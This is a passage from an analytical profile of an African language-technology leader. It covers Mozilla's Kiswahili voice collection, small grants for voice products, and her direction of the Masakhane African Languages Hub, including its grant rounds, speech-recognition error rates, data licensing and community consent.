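Women recorded 52% of the Kiswahili clips whose speakers gave a gender, compared with 37% in Kinyarwanda. The plan probably helped, but the comparison can't prove it, because nearly a third of the Kiswahili clips have no gender recorded and the Kinyarwanda organisers had also tried to recruit women. The Kiswahili collection is more clearly weak on age. Only ten contributors said they were fifty or over, and they recorded about 5% of the clips.

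In the AI Now Institute's *Linguistic Diversity* (2026), Chair said that patriarchal norms could keep women from taking part when a team came to collect speech, and that the team might need to persuade the chief or village headman first.

### Where the voices go

Potential contributors in Kenya often asked, "Where are our voices going?" The question was reasonable, since Kenyan phone companies had begun to develop electronic signatures from customers' voiceprints. Mozilla replaces speakers' names with codes and forbids anyone to try to identify the speakers. But a voice can itself identify a person, and Mozilla can do little to enforce the ban once strangers have downloaded the files. Chair had raised a similar concern about anonymised data in her criticism of POPIA.

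The licence raised a second problem, because CC0 lets a large foreign company use the recordings without paying or crediting the volunteers. Chair had said in the 2021 announcement that "people, not profit-making companies, are the right guardians" of how language appears in digital life. A Kenyan start-up can use the recordings on the same terms, and may have no other affordable source of speech, but the large company has far more money and engineers to develop a product. Some communities told Krewer they would prefer stricter terms, but at the time they could only accept Mozilla's or leave. The Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice* describes a 2025 pilot, led in its first phase by Lilian Wanzare in Nairobi, to design a licence that gives communities more control.

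### Eight Kiswahili products

In March 2022 Mozilla offered $400,000 for voice products in Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, mainly in farming and finance. Mozilla staff and an outside consultant chose eight projects, which could receive up to $50,000 each. ChamaChat was for savings groups, Imarika gave farmers climate advice, and Wezesha na Kabambe was a chatbot for women farmers that worked on basic phones without the internet. LivHealth, which covered livestock diseases, also gave 1,627 sentences back to Common Voice.

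Kiazi Bora ("quality potatoes") has the best-documented results. SEE Africa, a Tanzanian organisation, made an app with spoken information on growing and selling orange-fleshed sweet potatoes. The organisation trained 300 village women, three-quarters of whom had not known how to use a smartphone, and set up ten women-led groups to turn the crop into flour and pastries. One farmer said her children now ate three nutritious meals a day. These results come from SEE Africa's own account in the Mozilla Foundation's *Growing Skills, Confidence and Quality Potatoes in Tanzania*, which gives no figures for harvests, incomes or continued use of the app. The women also received training and a new way to earn money, so the app may have accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

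Core23Lab ran Haki des femmes ("women's rights"), the only Congolese project. It surveyed women in the mining provinces of Katanga and Lualaba and found that many had never legally married, largely because the licence cost too much, and so could not inherit land. It built a chatbot in Congolese Swahili to explain land rights, and on International Women's Day it began helping women legalise their marriages. Hundreds asked for help, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Lifting Up Women Through Land Ownership*.

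Those requests were for help with marriage papers, so they are not evidence that women used the chatbot. Core23Lab's *Haki des Femmes* includes a demonstration of the chatbot but no user numbers. The shared dataset may not have helped much with local speech. Only five of its 730,187 clips are labelled as Katanga's variety of Kiswahili, although most clips have no label for variety. The survey was arguably the more valuable result, because it identified an obstacle that legal information alone could not remove.

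Haki des femmes appears to be the project Chair later recalled with the most pride. She told TechCabal about tools that helped women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand land rights. She did not name the project, but Haki des femmes fits that description.

### Nine months off

Chair also became a non-resident fellow of the Africa Policy Research Institute. According to the institute's profile of her, she worked at Mozilla and used grants and fellowships to develop leaders and sustain feminist movements in Africa.

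She was still choosing grantees for Mozilla in spring 2023. By late August 2025 she had taken nine months off work and was directing the Masakhane African Languages Hub. If the break fell between the two jobs, she left Mozilla by late 2024.

Chair has not publicly tied her departure to any one event. She told TechCabal that the "song and dance" of convincing funders to value African projects had become too much, and described the strain of "having to prove that you are an expert in your own region". She was speaking of her years at several organisations and did not single out Mozilla. She called the break a privilege and used it to decide what she wanted to commit to.

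## Directing the Masakhane African Languages Hub

African language-technology researchers founded Masakhane in 2019, when hardly any datasets existed for the continent's languages. The name means "we build together" in isiZulu. Anyone who accepts the code of conduct can join, and Kotlarska (2026), in *AI for social good*, counted more than 1,000 participants in 30 African countries. They have published machine-translation results for over 38 languages and datasets in 20 languages for training software to identify names and parts of speech.

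The Masakhane Research Foundation, based in Kilifi, Kenya, receives grants for this work and hosts the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The Hub pays other organisations to make datasets, models and tools.

### Chair's appointment

The Hub grew out of a $10 million pledge to include African languages in AI models, made by the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Cheney (2025) reported in *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* that Masakhane was in talks with the donors about becoming a hub for the research. Masakhane advertised for a Hub director, with applications open until 9 March, and Chair was in the post by late August.

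According to Masakhane's advertisement, *Grants & Operations Manager*, the director sets the Hub's strategy, recruits its team, is responsible for its finances and reports to the Research Foundation's board. She also has to win multi-year funding and be the public face of grant proposals. Chair had told TechCabal that she was tired of convincing funders that African projects were worth their money, but the job she took involves a good deal of that work.

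Kathleen Siminyu chairs the board. She was a fellow on the Kiswahili programme when Chair worked on it at Mozilla. Tajuddeen Gwadabe, a computer scientist who previously managed research programmes for the Foundation, oversees the Hub's main projects and tracks their performance. The Hub also lists Chair as a member of the advisory council of Creative Commons, the non-profit behind CC0 and other open licences, and of the board of Pollicy, a Ugandan civic-technology organisation. In August 2026 Brittle Paper, a literary website, still named her as the Hub's director.

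### Eight million dollars and a billion people

In July 2025 Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave the Hub $3 million for work in more than 40 languages (Google, *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*). In September the Gates Foundation gave a larger grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months, which should last until about the end of 2028 (Gates Foundation, *Masakhane Research Foundation*, 2025). Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre also support the Hub.

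The Google.org and Gates grants total about $8 million. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney that about 40 African languages would need $50 million over four years. The whole Paris pledge, which may include the Gates grant, would cover a fifth of that.

The Hub's stated goal is to "empower" one billion Africans by 2029. The two grants amount to less than one US cent per person. The one billion figure makes more sense as a count of the languages' speakers than as a forecast of tool users.

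In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, Chair (2026) gave a target that is easier to check: 500 hours of recorded speech in each of 50 languages, or 25,000 hours in all. The total is about ten times the size of the Kinyarwanda collection in Common Voice. She wrote that with 500 hours, developers can adapt an existing model to a word error rate close to 10, or about ten errors for every hundred words spoken.

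Experiments by the company Sunbird AI and the researcher Badr Abdullah bear this out for some languages. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* gives their results:

| Language | Hours of training speech | Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 100 | Whisper | 10.9 |
| Kinyarwanda | 200 | Whisper | 9.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 500 | Wav2Vec-BERT | 9.6 |
| Kiswahili | 200 | Wav2Vec-BERT | 9.7 |
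| Kiswahili | 400 | Wav2Vec-BERT | 8.8 |
| isiZulu | about 250 | Wav2Vec-BERT | 16.3 |
| Kikuyu | about 140 | Wav2Vec-BERT | 25.2 |
| Fulani | 120 | MMS | 40 |

For Kinyarwanda and Kiswahili, 500 hours of training data is enough and may be more than needed, but isiZulu looks harder. CLEAR Global estimated that each doubling of the training data cuts the error rate by 19.2%, though it offers the figure only as an illustration. By that rule, isiZulu would still have an error rate of about 13% with 500 hours and would need roughly 1,200 hours to reach 10%.

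Kikuyu did badly for a different reason. Some recordings had no transcript, and the transcribers' software had encoded letters such as ũ in two ways. More hours of the same quality would have helped little, so a grantee who delivers 300 carefully prepared hours may do more for a language than one who rushes to deliver 500.

A rate of 10 is also less reassuring than it may sound. The measure gives every error the same weight, so a misheard greeting counts as much as a misheard dose. The Kinyarwanda recordings were mostly clear, with one speaker and no background noise, so speech in a busy clinic would probably produce more errors.

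Chair's most modest target is for at least 20,000 women to "meaningfully benefit" from Project ECHO (Enhancing Communications for Her Opportunities) by its end. ECHO is to support four AI projects in livelihoods and "low-risk" health. The Hub plans to design the tools with their users and evaluate them rigorously. How much this target means will depend largely on how the Hub defines a meaningful benefit, since a count of registered users would not show whether a tool had helped them.

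### Three rounds of grants

The Hub ran a pilot grant round in 2025. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* reports 93 applications from 22 countries. The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026) describes the 93 as shortlisted, which would mean more had applied. Four won grants, and in January 2026 the Hub was still working on their contracts.

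That month the Hub opened a much bigger call, for datasets in 50 languages. The Hub wanted speech recordings in 18 languages, balanced between women's and men's voices, and combined image, text and speech data in 40. It also wanted studies of how well AI models work in everyday African settings. Non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions could apply if they were based in Africa or had a presence there. If each of the 18 speech collections reaches 500 hours, together they will supply 9,000 of the 25,000 hours.

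LINGUA Africa followed in May 2026, run jointly with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Start-ups and universities could now apply, as could organisations outside Africa that had a meaningful partnership with people or institutions there. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* set out the suggested support, part of it in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud computing services:

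| Type of project | Cash, up to | Cloud credits, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developing models or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Applying them in a sector such as health | $250,000 | $400,000 |

The Hub received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, with 85% of the applications coming from Africa. In August it announced 26 awards at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, in Lagos. Some winners received cash and computing credits, while others received only credits, according to the Hub.

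Microsoft lists 21 of the 26 winners in Africa, three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates. The African winners make up 81% of the total, close to Africa's share of the applications, so overseas organisations had no great advantage in the selection. But the country listed is only a rough guide to who is in charge. The World Health Organization appears under Kenya, and KmerAI, listed in France, is recording three languages of the Cameroonian Grassfields.

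Ten of the projects have titles about health or medicine. Digital Umuganda, which organised the Kinyarwanda recordings for Common Voice, is making an AI tutor for community health workers. The Women Lawyers Association of Malawi is working on access to justice in Chichewa for women and girls, and Arusha Technical College is building an open resource for Tanzanian Sign Language.

Microsoft adds that the projects cover languages with more than 500 million speakers. If the Hub counts speakers rather than users, it could be halfway to its target of one billion before anyone has used the tools. The winners received their awards only a few months ago, and so far the three rounds have mainly selected grantees.

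### Unequal standards in the clinic

In her April 2026 article, Chair responded to a report in *The Economist* that leading AI models do worse in languages other than English. She treated this as a safety problem, because a health tool could give reliable guidance in English but misleading guidance in ChiShona or Hausa. Clinics are adopting such tools faster than developers are making them work in African languages.

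An example from South Africa supports her view. Brey told Cheney about an HIV chatbot for girls and young women. Its developers found that its language models did not recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease in men, so a girl who used that word might have received wrong or irrelevant advice.

More recorded speech alone would not have fixed this, because a speech recogniser can spell a slang word correctly and still pass it to a chatbot that has no information about it. Besides scarce data, the causes of the gap that Chair listed included limited computing power, models that work through English translation, and inefficient tokenisation (the splitting of text into pieces that a model processes). The Hub's planned tests in up to 100 African languages are the part of its plans closest to the clinic problem, because a ministry could use them to find out whether a tool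 is good enough before nurses rely on it.

### A rush for language data

Chair was more suspicious of the sudden interest in African languages when she spoke to the AI Now Institute in February 2026. She said that before the pandemic, people had laughed advocates of African-language AI "out of rooms" and told them the continent's problem was internet access, but that the cause had since become popular. She advised people to "follow the money", which she thought led to companies looking for new markets.

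Chair feared that better language technology would let states and companies monitor what people say in their own languages. She gave no cases, but software that transcribes a farmer's spoken question can also transcribe a tapped phone call, and police can train models on an open dataset as easily as a start-up can. The Hub's speech target would help make this possible in 50 languages. She also warned that digitising some languages before others could worsen political tensions in countries that already favour certain languages, so choosing 50 out of more than 2,000 is delicate.

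Some communities do not want anyone to digitise their language. Chair described younger people who wanted to record their language as a way to connect with family, and elders who answered "absolutely not" because the language was personal. She holds that if people refuse, collectors have to record the refusal and accept that the work will not happen. But she said "I don't have the answer" to the question of who owns a language and can give or refuse permission. She wanted the discussion to include officially recognised language councils and visits to the communities.

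Individual and collective permission can each override someone's wishes. If speakers decide individually, one willing grandson can overrule the elders. At a 2025 Internet Governance Forum session, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, panellists wanted to move from individual consent towards community governance. That protects the elders, but could let a village headman stop a woman who wants to take part.

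She argued for community-led data collection partly on grounds of quality. She had asked a generative AI platform about a name that sounded familiar in her own language, and learned that the software had strung syllables together because they "sounded" African, which speakers would have caught at once. She also argued that the people who built the early datasets should have a say in how others use them, although many can't get a visa or afford the flight to the meetings where this is discussed.

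No single organisation can cover Africa's more than 2,000 languages, so Chair wanted linguists, governments and African companies to pool what they have. The Hub has been working with the Lacuna Fund, an earlier funder of datasets, to trace the datasets its grantees made and keep them available, which is probably cheaper than recording the same languages again.

### Money from Google and Microsoft

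Some of the Hub's own money comes from Google and Microsoft. Chair did not name either company when she spoke of vested interests, and she has praised a project in which Google and the University of Ghana collected recordings of people with non-standard speech. When LINGUA Africa opened, she called its funding and computing "much needed". Still, both companies sell AI products and stand to gain from better data in languages their products handle badly.

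The cloud credits show this interest more clearly. In the largest category of LINGUA Africa grant, the credits could be worth more than the cash, and winners can spend them only with the two companies. A start-up that builds its service on Microsoft's cloud will probably keep paying Microsoft after the credits run out.

Brey said the Gates Foundation wanted a body of language data for "model builders writ large", which includes the biggest ones. Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a non-profit that promotes the use of data for social good, told Cheney that without more trained AI practitioners in Africa, the datasets might mainly serve large technology companies, which would download them and give little back.

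Chair can reasonably reply that if the companies paid for private collections instead of open ones, African developers would get nothing. In the interview, she objected to collecting languages without safeguards and governance, so she can take the money without contradicting herself as long as the Hub puts the safeguards in place.

### What the Hub asks of its grantees

The Hub's clearest rule is openness. Applicants in January 2026 had to make all their data, models and code freely available, according to Prime Progress' *African languages study grants now open*. fundsforNGOs, a site that summarises grant calls, gives CC BY as an example of an acceptable licence. CC BY lets anyone use the data, including for profit, as long as they credit the source. The CC0 licence Mozilla used did not require credit. Under the Hub's rule, volunteers would get credit but would not share in any profits.

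Copyright law does little for speakers either. According to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, whoever makes a recording owns its copyright, and that is often the collector, not the speaker. Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, objects that communities end up paying for products built on data they created.

*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) offers a different licence, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL). Its terms vary with the user's location and its level of development, and some users must share the benefits. African data holders can also set conditions for commercial users, according to CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Maseno University in Kenya became the first to use NOODL in 2025, for data in Dholuo. Open Future's *NOODL An innovation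 in open data licensing* (2026) still describes it as an experiment, with one licence applied to one dataset.

NOODL might not satisfy the Hub's rule, because an open licence, as usually defined, treats all users alike. The Hub would then have to choose between the widest possible use and better terms for the speakers. Creative Commons, which Chair advises, has begun to doubt its standard approach to licensing. *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* acknowledges that the organisation's work with research funders on CC BY and CC0 assumed that those terms suited everyone.

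The Hub has asked for less on consent. The January rules required grantees to comply with data protection law, obtain any national approvals and show that they were engaging with the community, but did not give the community a right to refuse. Chair wrote in April that the Hub was preparing guidance on licensing, attribution and safeguarding. The Hub also supports the Masakhane Playbook, a community guide to making datasets. Masakhane's *Build African language datasets, the right way* advertises the playbook as including consent and licensing templates, but in early May the consent template had only headings, such as "Your Rights", with no text under them. Muhammad's *Call for Chapters* invited contributions on consent, data sovereignty and fair pay. Final versions are due on 15 December 2026, by which time the Hub will have completed a round of LINGUA Africa awards.

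The glossary in Masakhane's playbook defines consent as documented permission that usually includes a right to revoke it. That right is hard to combine with a CC BY license, which is irrevocable. If a woman changes her mind, the project can leave her voice out of the next release, but it can't recall copies others have already downloaded. The project would have to explain this in the consent form before she records anything.
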